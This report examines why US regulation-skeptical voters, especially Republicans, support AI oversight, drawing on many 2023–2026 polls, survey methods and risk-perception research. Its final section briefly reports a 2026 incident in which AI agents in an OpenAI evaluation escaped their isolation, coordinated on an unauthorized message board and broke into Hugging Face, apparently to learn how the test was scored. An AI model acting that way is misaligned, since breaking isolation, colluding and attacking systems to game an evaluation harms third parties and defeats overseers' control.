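# When regulation-skeptical publics come to support AI oversight

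## What a regulation-skeptical public is

Regulation skepticism is the general belief that government regulates business too much, or that its rules tend to do more harm than good. In the United States, where most of the research comes from, a large minority of adults hold this view, and most of them are Republicans. Many Republicans also want the government to regulate artificial intelligence. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a national survey, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and a majority of Republicans agreed. Such support matters because AI oversight would be hard to pass, and harder to keep, without votes from people who dislike regulation in general. AI oversight here means any binding outside check on the people who build or use AI, such as required testing, audits, incident reports, licences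 or legal liability. Political scientists have studied this mix of general skepticism and support for specific government action since the 1960s, on subjects from unemployment to food safety.

### Who counts as a skeptic

Pollsters identify skeptics with very general questions. Gallup asks Americans every September whether government regulates business and industry too much, too little or about right. In September 2024, 42% answered "too much", including 69% of Republicans and people who lean Republican and 13% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. In November 2025, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 10,357 adults whether regulation of business does more good than harm, more harm than good, or about as much of each. Only 30% chose more harm than good, while 24% chose more good than harm and 44% chose about as much of each.

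That middle answer probably explains a good part of the gap. In 2024, when the survey offered two statements and no middle answer, 40% said regulation usually does more harm than good and 58% called it necessary, according to Pew Research Center's *Government's scope, efficiency and role in regulating business*. The surveys were about 19 months apart and their wording differed in other ways, so the ten-point drop doesn't cleanly measure the middle answer's effect. Still, it suggests that some people are skeptics only when they can't answer "it depends". A fair estimate is that three to four in ten American adults are skeptical of regulation.

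Skepticism of regulation differs from distrust of government, though people easily confuse them. Gallup's *Record-High 62% Say U.S. Government Has Too Much Power* found that the share of Democrats who thought the federal government too powerful rose from 25% to 66% in the year to 2025, during which Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Republicans fell from 75% to 58%. But the shares who said government was doing things better left to individuals and businesses stayed near their long-run averages, at 74% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. A Democrat alarmed by a president's use of power can still want stricter rules for banks. Doubts about the government's competence are common too. Chalfant (2026), in *Fewer say US federal government improves their lives, poll finds*, reported that 43% of adults think the federal government effective at improving people's lives, down from 51% in 2025.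 Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) showed that Democrats now doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans do, a reversal of the usual party order.

Being a Republican is not the same as being a skeptic, either. Three in ten Republicans did not say "too much" in 2024. *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues, 2026) sorted Americans into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions about values, and placed roughly 15% of Republicans and Republican leaners in groups to the left of centre. Firm objection to regulation is found mostly in one group, which Pew calls the No Apologies Right and which is very conservative and strongly pro-Trump. About eight in ten of its members say regulation does more harm than good, and no other group has a clear majority who say so (Pew Research Center, *No Apologies Right*,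 2026).

Republican answers also depend on who is president. During George W. Bush's presidency, between 35% and 56% of Republicans told Gallup that there was too much regulation; in 2011, under Barack Obama, 84% did. Goldberg, Owens and Woodworth (2026), in *Federalism Part 1*, pooled surveys from 1974 to 2025 and adjusted for control of Congress, unemployment, consumer sentiment and the sector in question. They estimated that under Democratic presidents 53% of Republicans call regulation excessive and 16% want more of it, compared with 46% and 28% under Republican presidents. Gallup's 69% figure dates from Joe Biden's presidency, so the figure under Trump is probably lower.

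Opposing a particular rule is also different from being skeptical of regulation in general. Someone may hate one licensing requirement but think most regulation worthwhile, or think there is far too much regulation but still want inspectors in every meat plant. *What Does It Mean that the Public Overwhelmingly Supports Specific Types*, from the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours regulation, cites a 2012 Pew poll that showed the second pattern nationally. In that poll, 52% of the public said regulation of business usually does more harm than good, yet between 70% and 89% wanted to keep or expand each of five specific kinds, including car safety.

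### The label and the policies

Political scientists describe this pattern by distinguishing symbolic ideology, the political label a person prefers, such as "conservative", from operational ideology, the specific policies the person supports. The distinction goes back to Lloyd Free and Hadley Cantril's *The Political Beliefs of Americans* (1967), which analysed Gallup surveys from 1964. Mayday Bookstore's summary of the book (2017) lists two results that show the split. In one, 75% agreed that the federal government has a responsibility to reduce unemployment and 18% disagreed. In the other, 76% agreed that anyone fit to work who wants a job can get one and live on the pay, and 21% disagreed. If the same people answered both questions, at least half of them held both views. Free's *Political Beliefs and Public Opinion* (1971) described most Americans as "ideologically conservative" on domestic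 matters and "operationally liberal".

Christopher Ellis and James Stimson supported the finding with much more data in *Ideology in America* (2012). They gathered 7,000 survey questions, dating back to 1956, about whether government should do more, less or the same in some policy area. Liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones in nearly every year, according to Political Wire's *Many conservatives are actually liberals* (2014), although Americans had preferred the word "conservative" to "liberal" for about 70 years. People who call themselves conservative but hold liberal policy views are known as "conflicted conservatives". Claassen, Tucker and Smith's *Ideological Labels in America* compared people's labels with their positions on 14 issues and estimated that over 30% of Americans are conflicted conservatives.

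Ellis and Stimson (2012), in *Ideology and American Political Outcomes*, traced part of the mismatch between people's ideological labels and their policy views to how people use the word "conservative" outside politics. A woman who is conservative about church, family and money may also call herself a conservative in politics without checking whether the label fits her views on pensions. Ellis and Stimson traced another part to confusion about what the terms mean in politics, which the media's portrayal of liberals and conservatives makes worse.

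The pattern persists in the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground National Questionnaire 2026* (2026), where 75% of Republicans favoured letting people buy into Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, at 55 instead of 65. Of the Republicans surveyed, 83% would let the government override a company's patent on some drugs developed with federal money.

These findings carry over to AI only in part, because Claassen and colleagues found conflicted conservatism most common on education and welfare spending, and people who want a government benefit don't necessarily want more regulation. Evidence on regulation itself is more useful, and it shows that general opposition to regulation largely disappears when pollsters name the industry. For *Industry Regulation* (2026), YouGov asked 1,116 adult citizens in March 2026 about a long list of industries, one at a time.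 In all 42 industries in the published table, including restaurants and fashion as well as health insurance, more people wanted additional regulation than wanted less. This was true of Republicans even for oil and gas (40% wanted more and 23% less) and firearms (38% and 29%).

### What "support" can mean

Most published polling figures on AI record how many respondents agree with a proposal that a pollster reads to them. Agreeing takes no effort and does not show how much a respondent cares.

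Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, and poll results on it depend heavily on how pollsters ask about it. In May 2026, Fox News asked registered voters how urgent it was for the government to address AI regulation. 40% said extremely urgent, and another 37% said very urgent. In October, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked registered voters to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Inflation came first with 22%. AI had no category of its own, and answers that fit no category totaled 2%. Some worries about AI may have been counted under "the economy" (12%), but hardly anyone volunteers AI as the country's most important problem.

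It is even harder to predict from a survey how people will vote or organise. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a January 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 71% of Republicans said they would prefer a local candidate who supports regulating AI. But the question covered only AI, and candidates in a real election also differ on taxes, immigration and party. The No Apologies Right, the only one of the nine groups in Pew's typology that firmly opposes regulation, also had the highest turnout in the 2024 election, at 83%. A Republican legislator who relies on polls of all Republicans may therefore overestimate how many supporters of AI rules will vote.

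### Polls, survey experiments and conjoint experiments

A poll asks the same questions of a sample that resembles the population. It estimates how many people would give a certain answer to that wording on that date, but it cannot show why. In 2025, Democrats' answers about government power shifted sharply while their answers about government doing too much barely changed. Gallup suggested a reason but acknowledged that only experimental research could settle the question.

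Survey experiments test whether wording or information changes people's answers. Researchers randomly divide respondents into groups, give each group different wording or information, and compare the answers. Because the groups are random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from what respondents were shown. In October 2020, Pew asked half its sample about "giving Black people equal rights with Whites" and the other half about Black people "having" equal rights with White people. The answers did not differ, so Pew could adopt the new wording without breaking its trend. An experiment on AI might show half the sample a news report about a dangerous malfunction and then ask everyone about mandatory testing. Researchers could then see whether the report changes opinion in the minutes after reading. They would need further studies to learn whether the effect lasts a month or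 survives an opponent's reply, and how many people would come across such a report in ordinary life.

In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two proposals whose features vary at random. One AI bill might have a federal agency test models and fine violators, while the other might have private auditors and no fines. After thousands of choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's chance of winning, averaged over all the other features. Suppose bills with private auditors win 55% of their match-ups and bills with a federal agency win 45%. Using private auditors instead of a federal agency then raises a bill's chance of winning by ten points. The method can separate the effects of features that appear together in real legislation. It can't show whether respondents want any bill at all, since the usual design makes them pick one. A feature can also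 win more often without majority support, because a minority who care intensely about it can outweigh a larger group who hardly notice it.

### The voter who wants less government and tested AI

A voter can tell Gallup that there is too much regulation of business and also want the government to review advanced AI models before release, as it reviews trial results for new medicines. Such voters are not rare. In an AI Policy Institute poll reported in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release. Has AI changed such voters' minds about regulation?

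If worry about AI had converted many people, Gallup's general "too much" share should have dropped as AI spread. It went from 46% in 2022 to 44% and then 42%, a change about the size of a poll's sampling error. People like her were also common in 2012 and in 1964, before there was any AI to worry about, so conversion is a poor explanation.

Gallup notes that the phrase "government regulation of business" might call to mind environmental rules, paperwork for small firms, banking oversight or much else. A respondent who answers "too much" is giving a quick verdict on whatever came to mind, mixed with her feelings about the party in power. She is probably not thinking of drug approval, and almost certainly not of AI models. Her answer shows a presumption against new rules, but not her view of an AI testing bill. An opponent of such a bill can still appeal to that presumption by calling the bill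 "more regulation".

Her support for testing may also be weak. "Formal review" sounds prudent, and the question mentioned no drawbacks. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) partly answers this objection. Its respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI that were before Congress. This is stronger evidence than support from people who heard no counterargument, though nobody in the survey had to give anything up.

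A regulation skeptic who already approves of testing drugs needs no special reason to support testing AI, because she is applying an old opinion to a new product. In the YouGov survey, 65% of Republicans wanted more regulation of the pharmaceutical industry and 77% wanted more regulation of AI. The AI figure comes from only 171 Republicans, so it could be off by around ten points either way. Much of the enthusiasm for AI rules therefore looks like ordinary operational liberalism. But support for more regulation was far higher for AI than for oil, guns or health insurance in the same survey, and that gap still needs an explanation.

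### Three explanations that could be wrong

One possible explanation for skeptics' support of AI oversight is perceived threat, the belief that something is likely to do serious harm, whatever the true risk. If fear of AI drives their support, skeptics who see more danger should want more oversight than equally conservative skeptics who see less, and information that raises fear should also raise support. The 2008 financial crisis fits poorly with this explanation, since Gallup found that it produced no significant jump in the share of Americans who thought business was regulated too little.

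Another possible explanation is job insecurity, a worker's own fear of losing a job or income. This can differ a good deal from automation exposure, researchers' measure of how much of a job machines could do. If job insecurity drives support for AI oversight, anxious workers should favor oversight more than secure workers and retired people do. The explanation is wrong if they don't, or if they want wage protection or retraining and don't care whether anyone tests the models. The YouGov survey gives a small early reason for doubt, because Americans aged 65 and over, most of them past working age, were the most likely to want AI "much more" regulated.

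The last explanation is elite cues, the signals from party leaders and other prominent figures that people use to form opinions. Skeptics may back AI oversight only because the leaders they trust have allowed it, or have not yet clearly opposed it. This fits with how Republicans' answers about regulation change with the president's party. But the signal is weak. When YouGov asked what Trump wants to do with government regulation in general, 48% said decrease it, 24% said increase it and 19% were not sure. If the explanation is right, Republican support for a particular AI rule should fall once the party's leaders plainly oppose it. If Republican voters know their leaders object and still want the rule, the explanation is wrong.

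## What skeptical voters say about regulating AI

In a November 2025 poll for the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress (*National AI Toplines*, 2025), pollsters asked 2,257 likely voters whether they worried more that the government would regulate business too much or not enough, and asked a nearly identical question about AI. Among Republicans, 61% worried about too much regulation of business and 25% about too little, but only 24% worried about too much regulation of AI and 62% about too little. Most Democrats worried about too little regulation in both cases.

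In this survey, 61% of Republicans feared too much regulation of business and 62% feared that AI will get too few rules, so between 23% and 61% of Republicans hold both worries. Among Republicans who fear overregulated business, that means between 38% and 100% also fear that AI will get too few rules. Pollsters could narrow that range by publishing the AI answers of regulation skeptics alone, but few do. Party is the usual substitute, but it is a rough one because 39% of the Republicans in this survey didn't say they feared too much regulation of business.

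### Support by party in 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI regulation in 2026 and published the answers by party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked its question twice, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results of both rounds. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* covers Vanderbilt University's February poll, and The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* covers CNN's September poll. A Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), gives the party figures from an October Reuters/Ipsos poll. The two most recent are *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, and a University of Southern California survey that Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026) describe in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*.

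| Poll | When and whom | Answer counted | Rep. | Ind. | Dem. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, in Axios | Feb 2026, 1,032 adults | Favor regulating AI | 61% | – | 56% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb–Mar 2026, 1,330 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 53% | 61% | 77% |
| Fox News | May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Protect the public interest before promoting innovation | 77% | 82% | 83% |
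| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Jun–Jul 2026, 1,320 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 58% | 61% | 80% |
| CNN/SSRS, in The Yeshiva World | Sept 2026, adults | Federal government has not done enough | 63% | 67% | 85% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in 商傳媒 | To 5 Oct 2026, registered voters | Support stricter government regulation | 61% | – | 80% |
| Navigator Research | Oct 2026 | Want more regulation | 61% | 56% | 74% |
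| USC, in Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | Oct 2026, 2,980 adults | Government is doing too little | 68% | 72% | 86% |

A majority of Republicans is in favor in every row. Fox asked about priorities, so its 77% is not quite comparable with the rest. In the other seven rows, Republican support ranges from 53% to 68%, with a median of 61%.

Republicans are less worried than Democrats about how fast AI is developing. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September, about half of Republicans and about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told the reporters that she had "all the normal concerns" but that the speed "doesn't really bother" her. Some Republicans apparently want AI regulated but not slowed.

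Figures for independents are the least reliable. In May, the first edition of Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 72% of independents thought the government had done too little, based on 115 people. In August the center republished the same spring interviews but also counted people who had named no party as independents. This enlarged the group to 162 people and lowered the figure to 61%. Other pollsters define independents differently, which may partly explain why they are the least keen group in Navigator's poll but fall between the parties in CNN's.

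Most pollsters publish results by party but not by ideology, so there is less published data on conservatives specifically. Balara (2025) reported one exception, a December 2025 Fox News poll that asked voters whether AI should develop carefully or rapidly. Eight in ten chose carefully. Conservatives were among the groups more likely to choose rapidly, but majorities of every group still preferred caution.

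### The trend since 2023

Republican support for regulating AI predates the current alarm about it. In a 2023 poll reported in Kasperowicz's *Regulate AI?*, 71% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats said it was very or somewhat important for the federal government to regulate AI. The 61% of October 2026 does not necessarily mean that Republican support has fallen, because someone can think regulation is somewhat important and also think there is already enough of it.

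*To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) reports similar results from a 2024 Pew survey, in which 58% said the government had not gone far enough in regulating AI and 21% said it had gone too far.

Only repeated questions can show a trend, and four pollsters have published one:

- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on 1,397 adults, 74% said in March 2026 that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In April 2025 it was 69%.
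- Navigator's "more regulation" share rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026.
- In Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, 64% of 1,074 likely voters said in September 2026 that the government needs to regulate AI, up from 61% in March.
- Annenberg's "too little" share went from 65% to 68% between spring and summer 2026.

All four rises are small, and Annenberg's is within sampling error, even among the 1,241 people it interviewed both times. But if opinion had not changed, the chance of four rises out of four would be one in sixteen, so a slow upward drift is more likely. In Quinnipiac's polling, most of the gain matches a fall in the share with no opinion, from 16% to 13%, while the share who thought the government was doing enough barely changed.

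Of these polls, only Annenberg's has a repeated measure for Republicans alone. The share of Republicans answering "too little" rose from 53% to 58%, and the share answering "about the right amount" fell from 38% to 31%. Each round included roughly 510 Republicans, so the five-point rise could be noise. CNN and USC found higher Republican figures in the autumn, which is consistent with a continued rise but could also reflect the change of pollster.

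### How the question changes the answer

Asking whether the government has done too little invites people to judge whoever is in office, which in 2026 was a Republican administration. On this wording, the parties differ by 24 and 22 points in Annenberg's two rounds, 22 in CNN's poll and 18 in USC's. The gap is 13 points when Navigator asks about "more regulation" and 6 points when Fox asks about priorities. Vanderbilt's Republicans were five points *more* favorable than its Democrats. But Reuters/Ipsos found a 19-point gap on stricter regulation, so this explanation is at best partial.

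Many of the Republicans who told Annenberg that the government had done "about the right amount" to regulate AI may have been approving of their own party's record. Only 9% of Republicans said it had done too much. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 69% of Republicans and Republican leaners said the government regulated business in general too much.

Republican support for AI oversight is highest when questions set safety against innovation, apart from polls about named proposals. Fox's 77% is close to the result in *Trump and AI* (2026), a topline that names no sponsor, in which 73% of Republicans put safety first and 18% put innovation first. Such questions favor safety, because few people will say that the public interest should come second. Support is lower when a question names a sharper drawback. In March 2026, when Napolitan News Service (2026) presented Chinese leadership in AI as a possible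 result of strict rules, only 48% of Republicans thought light regulation was the bigger risk.

Pollsters have the most freedom when they ask about a specific proposal, because they also write the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. It was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models. It was highest for requiring companies to build in guardrails against bioweapons and loss of human control, when the alternative was no regulation and users bore all responsibility for illegal activity. Among Republicans, 77% supported the guardrails over that alternative, while 61% supported government-led safety standards over company-led ones.

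The same survey also shows that wording can create or remove a party gap. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans backed a formal review process for advanced models, a 12-point gap. In a second version, published in the institute's own report, people were simply asked whether they supported or opposed the review, and 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans were in favor. The newspaper's version had 68% support overall, which matches the total for a question that compared the review to the one for new drugs and offered a light-touch alternative. If that is the question the newspaper reported, the comparison or the alternative raised support among Democrats and had little effect on Republicans.

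### One poll of 750 Republicans

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is an advocacy group that wants safeguards on AI. For its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), the polling company Morning Consult interviewed 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May. The sample excluded voters who only lean Republican. The margin of error is four points.

Respondents chose among three answers to a question about how the federal government should approach risky AI systems. Half said AI models should go through a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for new medicines. Another 41% said the government must approve AI systems as safe and secure before their release, and 9% said "neither".

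The first two answers total 91%, but they are nearly the same option, because the FDA has to approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. Respondents who preferred voluntary testing could only choose "neither", and those with no view had no suitable answer, although most of the other questions in the poll offered "not sure". The question also came late in the poll, after items about terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI, President Trump's support for some safeguards, and whether "Big Tech" should police itself.

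Two questions earlier, the same 750 people had been given a fairer choice. In that question, 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing for the most advanced systems, 17% wanted companies to test voluntarily, and 12% wanted no testing standards. About 216 people therefore did not choose mandatory testing, but only 69 answered "neither" on the later question. So at least 147 of the 750, about one in five, rejected a legal requirement and then picked an answer that amounts to one.

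The 71% is the better estimate of how many Republicans want mandatory testing, because that question also offered a lighter option. The two questions gave similar figures for outright refusal, with 12% choosing no standards and 9% choosing "neither". These are close to Annenberg's 9% who say the government has done too much, and to the 9% of Republicans in the Demand Progress survey who would let developers decide whether a model is safe to release. About one in ten Republicans therefore seem firmly opposed to any oversight of AI. Milder reluctance is more common, with 24% in the Demand Progress survey worrying more about too much AI regulation than too little.

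Pollsters commonly add together answers that share the word "regulate." The 64% headline figure in The Center Square's *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* combines two answers. Of the voters polled, 33% chose the answer that AI threatens humanity and the federal government must regulate the industry, and 31% chose the one that AI will eliminate many jobs without threatening humanity and the government must regulate it. The poll had no separate answer for voters who wanted rules to protect children or privacy.

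### Do advocacy groups get higher numbers?

The pollsters fall into four rough categories. Universities ran the Annenberg, USC, Vanderbilt and Quinnipiac surveys. News organizations paid for the Fox, CNN, Reuters/Ipsos and AP-NORC polls. Navigator is aligned with Democrats, and Rasmussen Reports is a commercial pollster with a following on the right. The AI Policy Institute, ARI and Demand Progress are advocacy groups that want AI regulated.

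A poll's sponsor seems to matter little on broad questions. Demand Progress found that 62% of Republicans were worried about too little AI regulation. Navigator and Reuters/Ipsos each found 61% and CNN found 63%, while university polls with comparable wording ranged from 53% to 68%.

Two surveys with different sponsors, methods and wording found the same level of support for mandatory AI safety standards. In the Demand Progress survey, 86% of likely voters said developers of advanced AI should have to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models, and 7% would leave the decision to the developers. Ten months later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 86% of adults favored requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. Demand Progress, a campaign group,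 used online panels and mentioned no drawback in its question. Quinnipiac normally telephones randomly chosen numbers.

Advocacy polls report higher support in their headlines because their sponsors choose which questions to ask and which results to feature. Nearly all of ARI's ten questions describe a danger or a safeguard. The AI Policy Institute claimed in a chart heading that every oversight measure it tested had more than 65% support among Republicans, but another chart in the same report shows 61% for government-led standards and 49% for coordinating standards with allies. A careful reader can correct the heading from the published data, but most people will see only the heading.

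Polls from sponsors who hope for low numbers would be a better test, but they are scarce. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, commissioned one with Rasmussen in spring 2025. According to Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), 72% of the 1,067 likely voters surveyed were very or somewhat concerned about AI, which suggests that safety groups aren't the only ones whose polls find worry. That question didn't mention regulation, however. Rasmussen's September 2026 poll comes closest to offering voters the skeptics' strongest argument. Its alternative was for government to stay out of the way and let the free market decide, and only 26% of likely voters chose that.

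### Where Republicans and Democrats differ

Most Republicans and Democrats consider AI risky, but Democrats are more likely to consider the risks very serious. In a July 2026 survey from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, while 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned.

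A pollster can make concern about AI look bipartisan or partisan by choosing how strong a worry must be to count as concern. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reported that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. That measure doesn't show how strongly they felt. The typical Republican supporter of AI rules probably sees a moderate risk, and a moderate worry is easier for a competing concern to outweigh.

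Republicans are also unsure more often than Democrats. In the Demand Progress survey, 24% of Republicans couldn't say whether they trusted AI companies to put safety first, compared with 14% of Democrats. On whether AI would get too much regulation or too little, 14% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats were unsure. But the gap was about as wide on regulation of business in general, 14% to 8%, so some of it has nothing to do with AI. The gap was largest in *Trump and AI*, where 42% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats had no opinion of the president's handling of AI policy.

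Republicans' lower exposure to AI may play a part. In Annenberg's summer survey, 28% of Republicans had heard little or nothing about AI, compared with 19% of Democrats. Republican opinion on AI could shift more than Democratic opinion, in either direction.

### Are these answers shallow?

Critics of such polls argue that people are reacting to a pleasant word like "safety" and would drop the view as soon as they had to give something up for it. Good evidence supports parts of this argument. One in five Republicans in ARI's poll contradicted themselves within three questions. In Annenberg's spring survey, almost everyone had a view on whether the government had done too little, but 33% of adults, and 37% of Republicans, couldn't say whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, which is a basic question about any AI law.

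Individuals also change their answers over time. Annenberg asked the same people in spring and summer what impact they expected AI to have on the country, and the correlation between their two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some of the movement is real change, and some is people picking a neighboring answer on a different day.

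In Pew's 2026 survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively (The Next Web, 2026). Many people who want rules evidently expect the government to write or enforce them badly, so a bill that names an agency and gives it a budget might lose some of their support.

Shallow opinions should vary from poll to poll, but Republican majorities for AI oversight appear consistently in polls by universities, broadcasters, a progressive project and campaign groups. They appear in both random samples and opt-in web panels, and whether the pollster asks about more regulation, the government's record or a particular test. They also persisted after the University of Maryland survey presented counterarguments. Support appeared even in Rasmussen's question, which didn't use the word "safety", so it doesn't seem to be only a reaction to that word.

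This reply counters the charge that sponsors or clever wording manufactured the result. It is less effective against the charge that the support is weak, because almost all of these polls ask for approval without naming a tradeoff. Quinnipiac's question about slower development is a partial exception, though many Americans would gladly accept slower development. The Napolitan question did name a tradeoff that Republicans care about, and Republican agreement dropped below half.

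## When a perceived threat raises support

Most Republicans who want AI regulated see it as a moderate danger, and their support weakens when a pollster mentions losing ground to China. Seeing AI as more dangerous might make their support firmer. But perceived threat can differ from actual risk, so alarm about AI may rise when the danger hasn't, or fade while the danger grows.

### Who is in danger

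In a 2023 survey, US adults agreed more strongly that AI may harm their country and future generations than that it may harm them personally. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of this survey, called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS), in which 1,099 people rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 4.39 for the statement that AI may harm them personally, 4.94 for harm to people in the USA and 5.07 for harm to future generations. Human extinction had the lowest average, 3.86, just below the neutral midpoint.

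This ordering probably helps the case for oversight. In *Sociotropic Politics* (1981), Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet showed that American voters judge governments more by how they think the national economy is doing than by their own finances. Views on other national policies may work the same way, though fear for one's own job may be an exception.

A threat to the nation differs from harm to the people in it because people fear for the country's power or self-government. A rival state or a company that grows too powerful can pose such a threat. According to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), 52% of voters in June thought Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47% thought the reverse. In 2019, 58% had named government and 35% Big Tech. People who fear companies more than officials have a reason to accept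 officials as a check on companies. But most firm skeptics are probably among the 47% who still fear government more.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Death tolls are a poor predictor of which hazards frighten people. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) described studies in which ordinary people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable and deadly each one seemed. Factor analysis, which finds ratings that rise and fall together, reduced most of these qualities to two dimensions. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. Unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk", is high for hazards that seem new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to cause harm. Bicycles scored low on both and nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both, while microwave ovens seemed unfamiliar at the time but not dreadful.

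The more dread a hazard inspired, the more people wanted strict rules to reduce its risk. Unfamiliarity predicted support for such rules much less well.

AI falls in several places on this map because people use the word for several things. A chatbot that drafts emails doesn't inspire dread and is now familiar to many people. A system that escapes its developers' control would score high on nearly every quality that makes up dread. Many Americans have the second kind in mind at least some of the time. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found 38% of adults very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. Criminals and hostile governments are familiar dangers, even when they use new tools.

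Comparing people by how much they use AI gives a rough test of how familiarity affects their views. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country badly over ten years, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. Some of that gap must exist because people who dislike AI avoid it. The share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI varied much less, at 71% of non-users, 70% of light users and 63% of heavy users. People who are comfortable with AI still want rules for it, which is roughly consistent with Slovic's results.

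### From an incident to oversight

The argument that a scare will win over skeptics depends on three premises: an incident makes people feel more threatened, people who feel threatened want government to act, and the action they want is oversight of AI. If each premise held for 70% of skeptics, independently of the others, only about a third would come to support oversight after an incident.

The obvious incident to test this on is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the platform while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation on them. The evaluation group METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated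 on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and the agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026), the state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

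Political scientists call an incident that suddenly puts a danger on the public agenda a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), required such an event to be sudden, uncommon, either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, and to become known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. The break-in easily meets the first of these conditions but does badly on public awareness, because most people in focus groups held that August had never heard of it. The direct damage was to a software company, and television had no wrecked plant or evacuated town to show.

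### Warnings from executives and a real case

Those focus groups are the most direct evidence on how the break-in affects conservatives. The message-testing firm Engagious ran them as dial tests, in which people turn a dial to record their reactions as they listen to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

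In July the researchers used a script that gave warnings from AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers removed the executives and told the story of the break-in in simple terms, which they report had a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants who might have dismissed the danger as scaremongering now treated it as real, and many were horrified. They also began to mention films and television, such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

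The tests can't establish that conservatives need an example where liberals will take an expert's word, because the August script differed in several ways at once. It dropped messengers whom conservatives may distrust, added an event, included an admission that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, and replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanizing. Any of these changes could have helped. A cleaner design would have played the executives to half of each group and the break-in to the other half, with everything else the same.

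Engagious published no group sizes or dial scores. Focus groups are usually small, and their participants influence one another. These participants also heard the break-in story after a careful build-up through jobs, children and privacy, which a news report would not provide. Engagious also wrote the opposing "techno-optimistic" script and judged its arguments weak, so the test does not show how persuasive the story would be against stronger arguments. The result is a promising hypothesis about conservatives based on very few people.

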